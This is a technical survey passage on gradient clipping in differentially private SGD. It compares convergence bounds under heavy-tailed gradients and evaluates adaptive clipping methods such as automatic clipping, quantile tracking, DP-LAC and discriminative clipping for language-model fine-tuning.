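Each training step estimates an average gradient, and errors in these estimates lead to errors in the final model. The theory is most complete for convex losses, where any local minimum is also a global minimum. Results are usually stated in terms of excess risk, which is the model's expected loss on new data minus the lowest possible expected loss.

Asi, Liu and Tian (2024), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*, gave an algorithm whose excess risk is, up to logarithmic factors,

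$$\frac{G_2 D}{\sqrt n} + G_k D\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{n\varepsilon}\right)^{1-1/k}.$$

Here $D$ is the width of the region the weights may occupy, and $k$ and $G_k$ correspond to $p$ and $M$. The first term is the usual error from learning from a finite sample. The second is $D$ times the error from publishing one average. No private algorithm can do much better in the worst case, because the bound nearly matches a known lower bound.

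Asi and colleagues needed more than clipped gradient descent to reach this rate. An earlier analysis had reached only the exponent $1 - 2/k$, which for $k = 4$ and $\sqrt d/(n\varepsilon) = 0.01$ gives 0.1 instead of 0.03. The clipping bias varies from one sampled dataset to another, and a few datasets with large bias can dominate its average square. Asi and colleagues therefore ran clipped training on several separate blocks of data and combined the answers, so that only a constant fraction of the blocks had to give accurate answers. They repeated this in phases, each searching closer to the previous answer.

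Published rates can look inconsistent because papers define $M$ differently. Kamath, Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Improved Rates for Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Data*, proved a lower limit of

$$\sqrt{\frac dn} + \sqrt d\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{n\varepsilon}\right)^{1-1/k},$$

which is $\sqrt d$ times larger. They bound the moment of each coordinate, and a vector whose $d$ coordinates are all around 1 has length $\sqrt d$. Replacing $M$ with $M\sqrt d$ in the formula for one average accounts for the difference. The same replacement multiplies the recommended threshold by $\sqrt d$, or about 30,000 for a billion weights, so a threshold can't be carried from one paper to another without checking this convention.

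Kamath and colleagues came close to their lower limit for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, but left a gap for convex losses in general. *Differential Private Stochastic Optimization with Heavy-tailed Data* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) closed that gap, up to logarithmic factors. Its simplest method clips every gradient and adds noise, much as DP-SGD does, and reaches the limit if $\varepsilon \le 1/\sqrt d$. With a billion weights ($d = 10^9$), $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about 0.00003, far stricter than anyone uses. A more elaborate method reaches the limit for every $\varepsilon \le 1$. It splits the data into groups, adds noise to each group's average and uses these noisy averages to correct its estimate repeatedly.

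Whether clipping is optimal also depends on the type of privacy guarantee. *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (Lowy, 2026) shows that noisy clipped gradients are no longer optimal when $\delta = 0$. The best rate then has $d$ in place of $\sqrt d$, and Lowy reaches it by altering the loss instead of clipping. This result doesn't apply to DP-SGD, which uses a positive $\delta$.

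All four of these papers assume a finite second moment, so the infinite-variance gradients that appear in much of the clipping literature need a separate theory.

### Thresholds that grow with the length of training

That theory developed around non-private training, and most of its theorems use a threshold that rises with the number of steps $T$. This is because random errors in the gradient partly cancel over many steps, while clipping can bias every step in the same direction, so longer training with a fixed threshold doesn't remove the bias. To prove that training reaches the exact optimum, Sadiev and co-authors (2023) set $C$ proportional to $M T^{1/p}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $M$ now measures how far single gradients stray from the true one. At $p = 1.5$, going from 1,000 to 100,000 steps raises this threshold about 22-fold.

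A cleverer proof can't avoid the problem. For any fixed threshold, Nekrasova and colleagues construct a convex problem with a single weight on which clipped gradient descent never gets closer to the optimum, on average, than an error proportional to

$$\frac{R\,M^p}{C^{p-1}},$$

where $R$ is the distance from the starting point to the optimum. This holds for $C \ge M$, as long as the error is below a ceiling set by the curvature of the loss. No step-size schedule fixed in advance helps.

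A growing threshold works badly with the noise added for privacy. To keep epsilon constant over more steps, the noise at each step must grow with $\sqrt T$. Averaging over $T$ steps reduces the noise by the same factor, so the remaining error is proportional to $C$ however long training lasts. If $C$ grows as $T^{1/p}$, the guaranteed accuracy gets worse with every additional step.

### A fixed threshold with private noise

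Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD*, proved the first high-probability guarantee for private clipped training that allows infinite variance and any fixed threshold. Such a guarantee covers nearly every run, while a guarantee about the average can hold even if a few runs go very badly.

Their general bound gives no credit for random sampling, but they note that the analysis also applies to a fixed dataset with one record drawn per step. Substituting the usual noise level for that case leaves two errors that don't vanish with more steps:

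$$R\left(\frac{M^p}{C^{p-1}} + \frac{C\sqrt d}{n\varepsilon}\right),$$

up to constants and logarithms. This is $R$ times the error from publishing one average, so the same threshold balances it. The expression requires $\sqrt d < n\varepsilon$ and $C > 4LR$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Under the second condition, the true gradient is always shorter than the threshold, and clipping affects only records that stray far from it. Below $4LR$, clipping may shorten the true gradient too, and the bound gains further terms.

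Giving up exact convergence makes training faster. The remaining errors shrink as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, compared with $1/T^{1/3}$ for the growing threshold at $p = 1.5$. After a million steps, these factors are 0.001 and 0.01.

The weights are guaranteed to come within this error at some step, but the guarantee doesn't identify which one. Finding that step requires evaluating the loss, which uses some of the privacy budget if done on private data. The step size must also be chosen to fit $M$, $p$, $L$ and $R$, none of which is known in practice.

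For non-convex losses, Khah and colleagues prove only that the true gradient becomes small at some step. This does not guarantee a good model, because the gradient can also be small on a plateau where the loss is still high. They leave open whether their non-convex bound is the best possible.

### Per-sample clipping without noise

Removing the private noise shows how much of the trade-off comes from privacy. Nobile and Grohs clip each record's gradient before averaging and add nothing, so this is clipping-only training. In their theory, the $k$-th record in a batch of $n$ has the threshold $M k^{1/p}$. The average clipped gradient then has an expected squared error of at most

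$$8M^2 n^{-2(1-1/p)},$$

even if the variance is infinite. The typical error therefore shrinks as $n^{-(1-1/p)}$, the same power of $n$ as in the private formula, without the factor for dimension and epsilon. Here the bias is balanced against ordinary sampling error. The method also needs no more gradients than the best possible method for non-convex problems, up to a constant factor.

This schedule would be awkward to combine with DP-SGD. For a batch of 64 with $p = 1.5$, the thresholds run from $M$ to $16M$, so noise scaled to the last record's threshold would be 16 times as large as noise scaled to the first's.

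Nobile and Grohs found that a constant threshold may work better in practice than a rising one. They trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-100 photos. It reached 64.6% test accuracy with a constant per-sample threshold of 45, 58.0% without clipping, and 58.8% when they clipped only the averaged gradient. They attribute the gain to a few images with very large gradients. Training took 162 minutes instead of 119, and for GPT-2 the extra time outweighed the benefit.

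They then tried an alternative that takes less compute on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, clipping the average gradient of each group of eight sequences. With the best of three learning rates, the validation loss fell from 3.292 to 3.283. The gain is small and comes from clipping groups of records, so it is weak evidence about clipping individual records.

### When clipping bias cancels

All the bias bounds so far assume the worst case, in which the long gradients point the same way. If they point in opposite directions, clipping removes about the same amount from each side.

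Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, made this precise. Write a record's gradient as $\nabla F + \xi$, where $\nabla F$ is the true gradient and $\xi$ is the record's deviation from it. If $\xi$ and $-\xi$ are equally likely, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle \nabla F, \text{clipped gradient}\rangle \ge \|\nabla F\| \cdot \min\!\big(\|\nabla F\|, \tfrac34 C\big) \cdot \Pr\!\big[\|\xi\| < \tfrac{C}{4}\big].$$

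When the right-hand side is positive, a small enough step along the average clipped gradient lowers the loss. Even with symmetry, this average may be shorter than the true gradient and therefore biased. The bias is zero at the optimum, where the clipped gradients cancel out.

The formula's guarantee depends on its last term, the probability that a gradient's deviation from the mean is shorter than $C/4$. Suppose a model has one weight $x$ and two records with targets $-3$ and $3$, and each record's loss is half the squared distance from $x$ to its target. The gradients are $x + 3$ and $x - 3$. With $C = 1$, clipping turns them into $+1$ and $-1$ for every $x$ between $-2$ and $2$. These cancel, so training can stall anywhere in that range. The deviations, $3$ and $-3$, are symmetric, but neither is shorter than $C/4$, so the probability is zero and the formula guarantees nothing.

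Chen and colleagues also give an asymmetric example, with targets $-3$, $-3$ and $9$. The loss is lowest at the mean, $x = 1$, where the three gradients are $4$, $4$ and $-8$. Clipping with $C = 1$ changes them to $1$, $1$ and $-1$, and their average of one third pushes $x$ down, away from the optimum. $x$ settles at $-2.5$, where the two nearby records have gradients of $0.5$ each, which offset the distant record's clipped gradient of $-1$. The average loss there is 22.1, compared with 16 at the optimum.

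| Threshold | Where training settles |
|---|---|
| $C = 1$ | $x = -2.5$ |
| $C = 4$ | $x = -1$ |
| $C = 8$ or more | $x = 1$ (the optimum) |

The bias in this example is the unusual record's lost influence. Someone worried about memorisation might welcome that loss, but it enters the theorems only as error, and none of them gives an estimate of what an attacker could recover from the model.

Asymmetry can also help when the long gradients tend to point towards the true gradient, because the clipped average then aligns with it better than symmetry alone would guarantee. To see which case is typical, Chen and colleagues projected gradients from private training on two real datasets onto random planes. The distributions were asymmetric at the start and soon became roughly symmetric. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because random two-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data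 often look symmetric even when the data are not, and a few rare records would hardly show up in them.

They also propose reducing the bias by adding symmetric noise to each gradient before clipping it. With enough noise, clipping distorts both sides of any gradient distribution nearly equally, so the bias shrinks. However, the noise makes the average gradient more variable and doesn't provide privacy by itself.

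### Billion-parameter fine-tuning

Fine-tuning all the weights of a billion-parameter model on 10,000 records at $\varepsilon = 8$ makes $\sqrt d/(n\varepsilon)$ about 0.4. With $p = 2$, the formula recommends $C = 1.6M$ and gives two errors of $0.63M$ each, or about $1.3M$ together, whereas publishing a vector of zeros would have an error of at most $M$. With a million trained weights, as in LoRA, the recommended threshold is $8.9M$ and the errors total $0.22M$, although $M$ would also change because the gradient covers different weights.

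Private fine-tuning works better than the first calculation suggests. Li and colleagues obtained good accuracy from pretrained models with hundreds of millions of parameters. One likely reason is that the formula gives noise in every direction equal weight, while the loss of a pretrained model may be sensitive to relatively few directions.

The optimisation theorems fit fine-tuning poorly in other ways:

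- Language-model losses are not convex, so only the weaker guarantee of a small gradient applies.
- The analysis by Khah and colleagues covers a batch size of one when it takes credit for random sampling, while VaultGemma's batches averaged over 500,000 sequences. The noise formula for that case also needs at least about $n^2\varepsilon$ steps, up to a constant. With 10,000 records and $\varepsilon = 8$, that would be some 80,000 passes through the data.
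- The theorems describe plain gradient steps, and many language-model experiments use Adam.

Starting from a pretrained model helps because the errors scale with the distance $R$ to a good solution, and that distance may be short. But $R$ and $L$ are unknown for a real model, so nobody can check whether a given threshold exceeds $4LR$.

These bounds can also make a low threshold look much worse than it is, because they measure the total size of the clipping bias, which harms training only by changing the direction of the average gradient. Suppose every record has the same gradient, of length 1, and $C = 0.1$. The clipping bias is 0.9, which the formula counts as a severe loss of accuracy. Yet the clipped average points in exactly the right direction, and a learning rate ten times larger restores the original step. The larger learning rate also multiplies the noise by ten, but the noise was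 proportional to $C$, so it ends up where it would have been at $C = 1$. Adam makes much the same correction automatically.

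## How are thresholds set in practice, and do rules built for heavy tails help?

A common way to fine-tune language models privately is to set the threshold so low that it shortens nearly every gradient. Li and colleagues got their best models this way. This also removes nearly all the differences in gradient length, including any heavy tail, so more elaborate rules have less to improve. Most of the alternatives reduce tuning or memory use. Discriminative clipping, a 2024 method designed for heavy tails, was reported to improve accuracy, but only on images, and its method of finding the tail probably works little better than chance.

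### Clipping almost every gradient

If $C$ is below the length of every gradient in the batch, clipping turns each $g_i$ into $C g_i/\|g_i\|$. All records then contribute vectors of the same length, and the DP-SGD update becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta C}{B}\Big(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|} + \sigma z\Big).$$

The learning rate and the threshold appear only as the product $\eta C$. A run with $C = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$ is the same as one with $C = 0.01$ and $\eta = 10$, so there is no point in searching over both. (Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, breaks the exact match because it depends on $\eta$ alone.)

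With Adam, $C$ almost disappears. In the notation of Tasnim, Sankar and Kosut (2026), in *DP-MacAdam*, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the noisy gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, then moves each weight by

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is a tiny constant, such as $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. Multiplying $C$ by ten multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt v$ by ten, so the step changes only through $\gamma$. This can matter for very large batches. With VaultGemma's noise multiplier and batch size, the noise in each weight's average gradient is about $1.2 \times 10^{-6}\,C$. At $C = 0.01$ that would be about the size of $\gamma$, and lowering $C$ further would shrink the steps.

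$C$ also cancels from the signal-to-noise ratio once every gradient is longer than $C$, and the ratio then depends mainly on the batch size. Li and colleagues define an effective noise multiplier $\sigma/q$, the noise multiplier divided by the sampling rate, and show that it falls as the batch grows if the number of steps and epsilon are fixed. In their runs on E2E, a task that turns tables of facts into sentences, models with a higher signal-to-noise ratio over the first 30 updates tended to perform better at the end of training.

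With the number of passes through the data fixed instead, the best models at $\varepsilon = 3$ combined a large batch with a high learning rate. They scored about 62 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, compared with about 65 for an older model trained without privacy. The small batches and low learning rates usual in non-private fine-tuning did considerably worse, so some of the poor results that people had blamed on the noise added for privacy probably came from bad settings.

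Published thresholds are hard to compare. Tasnim and colleagues use $C = 1$ for their baselines on small image models. Mehmood, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *DP-LAC* that values between 2 and 10 worked best for a language model with about a billion parameters, but their threshold limits the total weight change from one user's data rather than the length of a single gradient. Whether a threshold is low also depends on the lengths of the gradients or weight changes it clips, and few papers report those.

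### Low thresholds and the theory

Theorems about clipping usually call for larger thresholds than this. *Differentially Private SGD Without Clipping Bias* (2024) summarises earlier work as proving convergence only for large thresholds that depend on properties of the problem. Many heavy-tail theorems also use a threshold that grows with the number of steps, though Khah and colleagues later covered fixed thresholds.

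The recipe and the theorems conflict less than they seem to, because the theorems are about approaching the exact optimum on worst-case data, and private fine-tuning stops well before it reaches the optimum.

The formula for publishing one average also gives a fairly low threshold when the model is large and the dataset is small, as in the earlier billion-parameter example. The tail exponent then makes little difference. Heavy tails call for much larger thresholds only when there is enough data to keep the noise low.

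Normalising has a drawback. In Chen and colleagues' example with targets $-3$, $-3$ and $9$, a low threshold left the model near the two similar records, and no learning rate would have fixed that.

### The privacy cost of tuning

Choosing $C$ by comparing models trained on private data is itself a computation on that data. Suppose an engineer trains five models with different thresholds and keeps the most accurate. One unusual record could determine which model is kept, so the choice can reveal something about that record. If the privacy budgets are simply added, five runs at $\varepsilon = 2$ use a total of $\varepsilon = 10$.

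Better bounds are possible because the engineer releases only one of the models. Mehmood and colleagues rely on a 2019 theorem by Liu and Talwar, under which tuning at most triples epsilon. A total budget of 8 then leaves about 2.7 for each run. However, the theorem assumes that $\delta = 0$ and that the search tries a random number of settings. DP-SGD has a positive $\delta$, and a fixed grid of settings needs its own analysis, so dividing by three is only an approximation.

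Tuning also takes time. Trying five values of a fixed threshold takes five full training runs. Some adaptive methods have three settings of their own, and trying five values of each takes 15 runs if the engineer tunes them one at a time, or 125 if she tries every combination. In the experiments by Mehmood and colleagues, one run took 7 to 11 hours on five GPUs.

Engineers can reduce the tuning they do on private data. Li and colleagues tuned their settings on E2E and reused them for their other tasks, so the search used no private data from those tasks. An engineer using Adam can also fix the clipping threshold $C$ at a low value and search only over the learning rate.

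### Automatic clipping

Automatic clipping, which Bu and co-authors proposed in 2023, makes normalisation explicit. It replaces each gradient with

$$\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\| + \gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is a small constant such as 0.01 (a different constant from Adam's). The result is always shorter than 1, so the usual noise gives the usual guarantee, with no extra privacy budget.

A gradient of length 40 comes out at 0.9998 and one of length 0.5 at 0.98, so the tail has almost no effect. Only very short gradients stay short. One of length 0.001 comes out at 0.09, about a tenth of the length of the others, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.1 would leave it at a hundredth of their length. Automatic clipping therefore gives more weight than a fixed threshold does to records that the model already predicts well.

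Automatic clipping seems to perform about as well as a fixed threshold on language models. Mehmood and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama, a language model with about a billion parameters, to classify the sentiment of sentences in the SST-2 dataset. At $\varepsilon = 4$, automatic clipping reached 63.6% accuracy and a fixed threshold of 8 reached 63.9%. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the figures were 84.8% and 84.6%. We would expect results this close if nearly all the updates were longer than 8, since both methods would then be normalising them.

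### Tracking a quantile

Another option is to choose what fraction of gradients to clip and let the threshold follow. In the method of Andrew and co-authors (2021), the training program counts the gradients shorter than $C$ at each step, adds noise to the count, and adjusts the threshold:

$$C \leftarrow C \exp\!\big(-\eta_C(\tilde b - \kappa)\big).$$

Here $\tilde b$ is the noisy fraction of gradients below $C$, $\kappa$ is the target fraction, and $\eta_C$ sets how fast the threshold adjusts. If the target is 0.5, the noisy fraction is 0.7, and $\eta_C = 0.2$, the threshold falls by about 4%.

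This rule works well under heavy tails because it uses only the count. A gradient a thousand times longer than $C$ raises the threshold no more than one just above $C$ does. One record could much more easily move a threshold based on the average length.

The count uses some of the privacy budget, usually 1% to 10% in the experiments by He and colleagues. If $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier without the count, $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each count, and there are $K$ thresholds, the gradients need a noise multiplier of

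$$\sigma_{\text{new}} = \Big(\sigma^{-2} - \frac{K}{(2\sigma_b)^2}\Big)^{-1/2}.$$

With one threshold, $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma_b = 5$, this is 1.005, so the gradients get only 0.5% more noise. The count is typically wrong by about five records, which hardly matters in a batch of a thousand.

### Clipping by layer or device

He and colleagues used this quantile method to give each layer of the network its own threshold, mainly for speed. Ordinary clipping requires the length of the whole gradient, which is known only after the backward pass has gone through every layer. Per-layer clipping can process each layer as soon as its gradient is ready. In their GPT-2 test, private training ran less than 15% slower than non-private training and used about the same memory.

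Per-layer clipping can change a gradient's direction. Suppose a record's gradient has length 3 in one layer and 40 in another. With a threshold of 1 per layer, both parts are cut to length 1. Ordinary clipping with the same overall limit, $C = 1.41$, cuts them to 0.11 and 1.41. Per-layer clipping cuts a gradient most where it is unusually large and keeps more of the rest.

With fixed thresholds, this hurt accuracy. RoBERTa-base reached 89.7% on SST-2 at $\varepsilon = 8$, compared with 91.7% for ordinary clipping. Adaptive thresholds matched or beat ordinary clipping for the same number of passes through the data.

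The same researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, which is too large for one device. They gave each device its own threshold so that the devices didn't have to exchange gradient lengths for every record. On a summarisation task at $\varepsilon = 1$, the privately fine-tuned GPT-3 did better than the largest GPT-2 fine-tuned without privacy. This was mostly because GPT-3 was a stronger starting point, so the result is little help in judging whether per-device clipping is more accurate than ordinary clipping.

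Giving each group of weights its own threshold also allows each group its own noise level. If two groups have thresholds of 1 and 10 and the noise multiplier is 1, adding the same noise to every weight requires a standard deviation of about 10. Splitting the privacy budget equally between the groups, as He and colleagues did for GPT-3, gives a standard deviation of 1.4 in the first group and 14 in the second.

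### DP-LAC

DP-LAC is designed for federated learning, in which each user's device trains on its own data and sends only the resulting weight change to a server. The privacy unit is the user, and $C$ limits the length of the whole weight change.

In the first round, each device tries clipping its own weight change to several fractions of its length, with simulated noise. It finds the clipped length whose loss is closest to the loss without clipping or noise, then votes for the nearest of 27 public thresholds between 0.1 and 80. Each device gets one vote, however large its weight change. The server adds noise to the vote counts and starts with the winning threshold.

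After that, the server lowers $C$ as the model improves. If $v_t$ is the loss on a validation set after round $t$,

$$C_t = C_{t-1} \cdot \min\!\Big(1, \frac{v_{t-1}}{v_{t-2}}\Big).$$

If the loss falls steadily to half its initial value, the threshold $C$ also halves. But $C$ can never rise, so a fluctuating loss keeps lowering it. If the loss alternated between 1.0 and 1.1, $C$ would fall by 9% every second round and be less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value after 200 rounds.

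The vote replaces the first training update and uses the same noise multiplier, so it needs no extra privacy budget. The later adjustments avoid using privacy budget only if the validation set is public. In the experiments, it came from the same dataset as the training data. Mehmood and colleagues offer another version for cases with no public data, which uses a third of the privacy budget to estimate users' losses. On SST-2 at $\varepsilon = 4$, this version reached 73.7%, compared with 78.1% for the main version.

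DP-LAC had a reported average gain of 6.6 points over the best previous method. In most of the comparisons behind this figure, the other methods had only a third of the privacy budget, to account for tuning. But DP-LAC also did well when every method had the full budget and started at $C = 8$. On SST-2 at $\varepsilon = 4$, it reached 84.4%, about 20 points more than a fixed threshold.

There are two reasons for caution. First, results vary a lot between runs. The private vote also chose an average starting threshold of 8.0 in that setting, yet accuracy was then 78.1% instead of 84.4%, with each figure averaged over three runs. Second, the server adds the average clipped change directly to the weights, with no separate learning rate. If nearly all changes are longer than $C$, lowering $C$ over time is the same as lowering the learning rate. The gain may therefore come from a better learning-rate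 schedule, which an engineer could get without adaptive clipping.

DP-LAC also beat automatic clipping when fine-tuning the larger Qwen3-4B to summarise chat conversations. At $\varepsilon = 4$, DP-LAC scored 36.6 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with human-written text, while automatic clipping scored 33.9.

### Scaling each weight separately

AdaClip, which Pichapati and co-authors introduced in 2019, adapts clipping to each weight. It subtracts a running average $m$ from the gradient and divides each entry by a scale $b$:

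$$w = \frac{g - m}{b}.$$

It then clips $w$ to length 1, adds noise, and reverses the scaling. It estimates $m$ and $b$ from earlier gradients that already contain the noise, so this uses no extra privacy budget.

AdaClip sets each weight's scale in proportion to the square root of its gradient's usual standard deviation. Suppose two weights have gradients with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. Ordinary clipping at $C = 1$ adds the same noise to both. AdaClip leaves the noise on the first almost unchanged and cuts the noise on the second tenfold.

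AdaClip also clips large gradients by different amounts depending on their direction. In the same example, a gradient of length 1 along the first weight passes through unchanged, while one of length 1 along the second shrinks to 0.1. Records therefore lose the most influence when their gradients mainly affect weights that other records rarely change. If rare text has gradients like this, AdaClip would reduce its influence more than ordinary clipping does.

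Tasnim and colleagues combined this scaling with Adam in DP-MacAdam. On CIFAR-10 photographs, DP-MacAdam reached 59.4% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 10.4$, compared with 58.9% for private Adam, but only 48.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.66$, compared with 49.9%. Plain AdaClip did no better than guessing at $\varepsilon = 1.11$, but its learning rate was a hundred times lower than DP-SGD's, which may explain much of the failure.

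DP-MacAdam has no threshold to tune, but it needs upper and lower limits on the estimated variances, and these differed greatly between the two image datasets tested. It is unclear how well the method would work on a language model, where it would have to estimate a separate scale for each of perhaps a billion weights from very noisy gradients.

### Randomised clipping

Exact clipping needs each gradient's length, which takes a lot of memory to calculate for long texts. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs and a record of 8,192 tokens, ghost clipping stores about 134 million numbers per record, and building the layer's gradient directly takes about 17 million. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) presents DP-SGD-RC, which multiplies the gradient by a small random matrix and estimates the gradient's length from the result. With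 32 random columns, this takes about half a million numbers.

The estimate of a gradient's length is sometimes too low, which leaves the clipped gradient longer than $C$. For the least favourable gradients, the estimate is typically off by about an eighth. The privacy proof accounts for this by averaging over the possible errors in the worst case, and the noise multiplier needed is close to the usual one. Otherwise, the method treats large gradients as ordinary clipping does.

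On Llama 3.2 1B, the method matched the accuracy of exact clipping in classification, question answering and summarisation of long texts. For the largest linear layer, it used up to 40% less memory and half the computation.

### Discriminative clipping

Discriminative clipping gives gradients in the tail a higher threshold than the rest, so that they lose less information. Each step works as follows.

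1. Draw $k$ random directions from a heavy-tailed distribution. The main experiments use $k = 200$.
2. Scale every gradient to length 1, and measure how much of its squared length lies along those directions. This number, the trace, is between 0 and 1.
3. Add noise to each trace, rank the records, and label the top 10% as the tail.
4. Clip the tail at $c_1$ and the rest at $c_2$, add noise scaled to each threshold, and combine the two groups.

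By default, the noisy ranking uses half of the privacy budget, so at a total of $\varepsilon = 8$, the ranking and the gradients get 4 each.

The method sets $c_1$ to ten times $c_2$. Ignoring constants, its theory gives a ratio of $\log^{3/2}(1/\delta)$ for sub-Weibull tails with $\theta = 2$. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, that ratio is about 11 with base-10 logarithms, which is where the factor of ten comes from. With natural logarithms it is about 39, so the theory doesn't really single out ten.

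The table compares several clipping rules on the earlier batch, which has gradients of length 0.5, 1 and 40, using a noise multiplier of 1. It leaves out the privacy budget used for quantiles and ranking, and it assumes that discriminative clipping identifies the longest gradient correctly and adds noise once per group.

| Rule | Lengths after clipping | Largest record's share | Noise per entry |
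|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, $C = 0.1$ | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 33% | 0.1 |
| Automatic, $\gamma = 0.01$ | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 34% | 1 |
| Quantile, at the median | 0.5, 1, 1 | 40% | 1 |
| Discriminative, 0.1 and 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 1 | 83% | 1 |

Discriminative clipping restores much of the outlier's influence but weakens the signal from ordinary records relative to the noise. Both groups update the same weights, so the noise for the higher threshold affects both. An ordinary record's signal goes from being as large as the noise to a tenth as large.

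#### The convergence claim

The developers prove a bound on the average size of the true gradient during training. For heavy-tailed records, the bound includes the factor $\log^{2\theta}(\sqrt T)$ and, when $\theta > 1$, also $\log^{\theta-1}(T/\delta)$. For the other records, a smaller factor, $\log(\sqrt T)$, replaces these. The final bound averages the bounds for the two groups, weighted by their shares of the records, so a tail containing 10% of records gets 10% of the weight.

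With $\theta = 2$, $T = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the combined bound is only about ten times better than the bound for ordinary DP-SGD. The heavy-tailed bound is about 2,000 times the other one, so it dominates the average even with a weight of one tenth. The proof also derives each bound separately and then averages them, although a real training run mixes both kinds of record at every step. The paper motivates the method with infinite variance, but its theorems assume sub-Weibull tails, whose variance is always finite.

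#### Does the ranking find the tail?

Step 2 scales every gradient to length 1, so the ranking can only pick up differences in direction. The random directions contain no information about the data.

The noise makes this worse. The network in the ImageNette experiments has 2.5 million weights, so 200 random directions capture on average about 0.00008 of a gradient's squared length. The noise has to hide a change of up to 1, and at $\varepsilon = 4$ over all of training its standard deviation would be above 1. This is more than 10,000 times the typical trace, so the selected 10% would be close to a random sample.

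The developers' own tests give mixed evidence on this. Removing the projection lowered accuracy on one dataset from 33.7% to 29.3%, which suggests that the projection helps. But reducing the ranking's privacy budget from 4 to 2 and raising the gradients' budget from 4 to 6 increased accuracy slightly, to 34.3%.

#### The privacy proof

The privacy argument for the ranking is that each trace can change by at most 1 and receives noise scaled to that limit. This works if neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record and the batch size is fixed, because only one noisy trace then changes and, given the noisy traces, every other record stays in its group.

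DP-SGD is defined here with neighbouring datasets that differ by adding or removing one record. A new record that enters the top 10% can therefore push another record out. The tail's sum then gains one gradient of length up to $c_1$ and loses another, so it can change by up to $2c_1$, but the noise is scaled only to $c_1$. The displaced record also changes the other group's sum. A fixed cutoff for the noisy trace, instead of a ranking, would avoid this problem.

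The method's privacy accounting also needs checking. It adds one epsilon for the ranking to another for the gradients, but both steps use the same random batch. If each epsilon is separately reduced to account for random sampling, the sum may understate the total privacy loss. Analysing the two steps together, as He and colleagues do for gradients and quantile counts, avoids this problem.

#### Results

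The developers tested the method on four image datasets and on "heavy-tailed" versions of two of them. All results below are at $\varepsilon = 8$.

| Dataset | DP-SGD | Discriminative clipping | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Heavy-tailed CIFAR-10 | 58.0% | 62.6% | 71.7% |
| ImageNette | 66.8% | 69.3% | 71.7% |
| Heavy-tailed ImageNette | 25.4% | 33.7% | 39.9% |

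The gains are largest on the heavy-tailed versions, but "heavy-tailed" there describes the class sizes. Classes in heavy-tailed ImageNette range from nine to 946 images. Tang and colleagues' experiment showed that a model can fail on rare classes even when every gradient has the same length. The developers also acknowledge that the dataset's 2,345 images are barely enough to train the model.

A larger effective learning rate could explain some of the improvement. If every gradient is longer than its threshold, giving a tenth of the records a threshold ten times higher makes the sum of the clipped gradients' lengths 1.9 times as large. Ordinary DP-SGD would get the same increase from a higher learning rate, so a fair comparison requires tuning the learning rate separately for each method.

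### Which gains carry over to language models?

The evidence for low thresholds is the most useful for language models, because it comes from fine-tuning them and using a low threshold adds no overhead. Per-layer and randomised clipping have also worked on text, but their main benefits are speed and memory. DP-LAC has the best evidence of higher accuracy, although a learning-rate schedule might improve it as much.

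The evidence discussed here for AdaClip, DP-MacAdam and discriminative clipping comes from work on images. None of the language-model experiments shows that a method helped because it handled heavy-tailed gradients better. A test would compare a heavy-tail rule with plain normalisation on text, with the same total epsilon and a tuned learning rate for each, and record per-example gradient lengths. For now, a low fixed threshold with Adam is a sensible default, and most tuning effort is better directed at the batch size and learning rate.

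## Can a robust loss replace clipping?

A robust loss alone can't replace clipping in private language-model training, because the privacy guarantee requires a limit on the length of each record's gradient and a robust loss doesn't provide one. Clipping shortens a gradient after it is computed, whereas a robust loss limits the pull of badly predicted examples from the start. In linear regression, clipping is equivalent to using a particular robust loss, but this isn't true in a language model. Some altered losses do reduce memorisation, but without a privacy guarantee.

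### Linear regression

Suppose a model predicts a number $y$ from an input vector $x$ as $x^\top\theta$, and the loss is half the squared error. The per-example gradient is $-r\,x$, with length $|r|\,\|x\|$, where $r = y - x^\top\theta$ is the error. Clipping to length $C$ doesn't change the gradient when $|r| \le C/\|x\|$. Otherwise, it has the same effect as replacing $r$ with $C/\|x\|$ or $-C/\|x\|$, whichever has the same sign as $r$.

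The Huber loss, a standard tool in robust statistics, is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

$$H_B(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 r^2 & \text{if } |r| \le B \\ B\big(|r| - \tfrac12 B\big) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The slope of the Huber loss equals the residual $r$ up to the cutoff $B$ and stays at $B$ or $-B$ beyond it. Setting $B = C/\|x\|$, where $C$ is the clipping threshold and $x$ is the record's input, therefore gives exactly the clipped gradient, whatever the weights are. Brown, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024) point out in *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* that this cutoff differs from record to record. With $C = 1$, a record whose input has length 1 has a cutoff of 1, and a record whose input has length 10 has a cutoff of 0.1.

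In Chen and colleagues' regression example with targets $-3$, $-3$ and $9$, every input equals 1, so clipping at $C$ gives a Huber loss with cutoff $C$. Lowering $C$ therefore moves the solution from the mean of the targets towards their median, $-3$.

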